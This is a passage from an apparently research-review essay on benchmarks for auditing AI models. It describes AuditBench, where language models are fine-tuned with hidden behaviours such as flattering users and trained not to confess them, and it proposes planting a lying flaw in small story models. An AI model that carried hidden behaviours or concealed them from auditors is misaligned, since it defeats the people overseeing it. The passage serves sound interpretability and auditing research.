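### Benchmarks with one side missing

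The largest debugging benchmark among these studies contains only dense models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each fine-tuned to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess it. They also made versions from Qwen 3 14B, another dense model.

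An AI agent then investigated each model. It could chat with the model in every condition, and in most it also had one extra tool. Finally, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right.

| What the agent could use | Hidden behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
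| Chat, plus steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model, and the three most successful tools didn't use the model's internals. A joint test of the two traditions would therefore need a group that can only question each model. If that group does better than groups that read either model's internals, it matters much less which internals are easier to read.

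Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools could produce accurate clues without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, couldn't separate useful clues from noise, or failed to turn a clue into a hypothesis. Someone reading a transparent model's concepts could have the same trouble, even if every concept had an accurate name.

Researchers could try to add a transparent model, because the team released its training data and its method for planting the behaviours. Steerling-8B is the obvious candidate, but it follows instructions poorly, so it might not learn the behaviours reliably. Researchers would also need a dense model of similar ability. Finally, fine-tuning would plant the behaviour after Steerling had learned its concepts, so the behaviour might depend mostly on the unnamed concepts.

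Other benchmarks have similar gaps.

| Benchmark | Models tested | What it measures | What a joint test would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench | Dense chat models | Hidden behaviours identified | A transparent chat model with the same behaviours |
| AXBENCH | Dense Gemma models | Concept detection and steering | A transparent model with matching concepts |
| *Measuring What Matters* | Concept bottleneck models | Improvement from a limited number of corrections | A dense network with a probe, like the one Laguna and colleagues used |
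| Delzer and Bender | Dense image classifiers | How well a classifier generalises after repair | A part-prototype or concept model with the same flaw |

Delzer and Bender's test may be the easiest to extend. The flaws in its images are known in advance, and transparent image classifiers are much closer to dense ones in accuracy than Steerling is to leading language models. Researchers could also train a part-prototype network on those images without labelling any concepts.

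### Cheaper ways to run a joint test

AI analysts could reduce the effort of finding participants. AuditBench involved more than 11,000 investigations, with 16 runs for each model and set of tools, far more than human experts could realistically complete. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used the same automated analyst on sparse and dense models to try to explain individual weights. They also repeated their main results with language models from other developers, and the sparse models still did better.

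AI analysts and people may find different things easy. For example, Chen's simulated agents could reliably detect a bug that human workers often missed. Chen and colleagues recommend using such agents to choose what to test on people, not to replace human participants. But if AI agents end up doing most of the debugging, their results will matter whether or not they match people's.

Researchers can also share pairs of sparse and dense models, so new teams don't have to train their own. Korznikov and colleagues released 28 sparse models and seven dense ones, all trained from the same random seed on the same stories in the same order. They also released copies saved after each tenth of training, which researchers could use to find when a flaw first appears.

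These models learned from ordinary stories, so testers would have to plant a flaw. They could change the stories so that every character called Tom lies, retrain a sparse model and a dense one to equal loss, and ask analysts to find out what is wrong with each. The models are small enough to make this practical, but a flaw in a five-layer story model may be much easier to find than one in a capable chatbot.

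Larger pairs of sparse and dense models are becoming easier to make. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained one design, with about 416 million parameters, at five levels of sparsity from fully dense to 90% zeros. OpenAI's sparsest models are much sparser than that. Drori's public code for training weight-sparse models, described in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, runs about three times as fast as OpenAI's in Drori's tests.

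*Position* suggests another way to save money. Researchers could run a human study on a particular task, check which automated scores predict how well people do, and use those scores in later experiments. For a joint test, they would have to check each score on both kinds of model, because a score that predicts how many bugs people find in a transparent model may not predict how many they find in a dense one.
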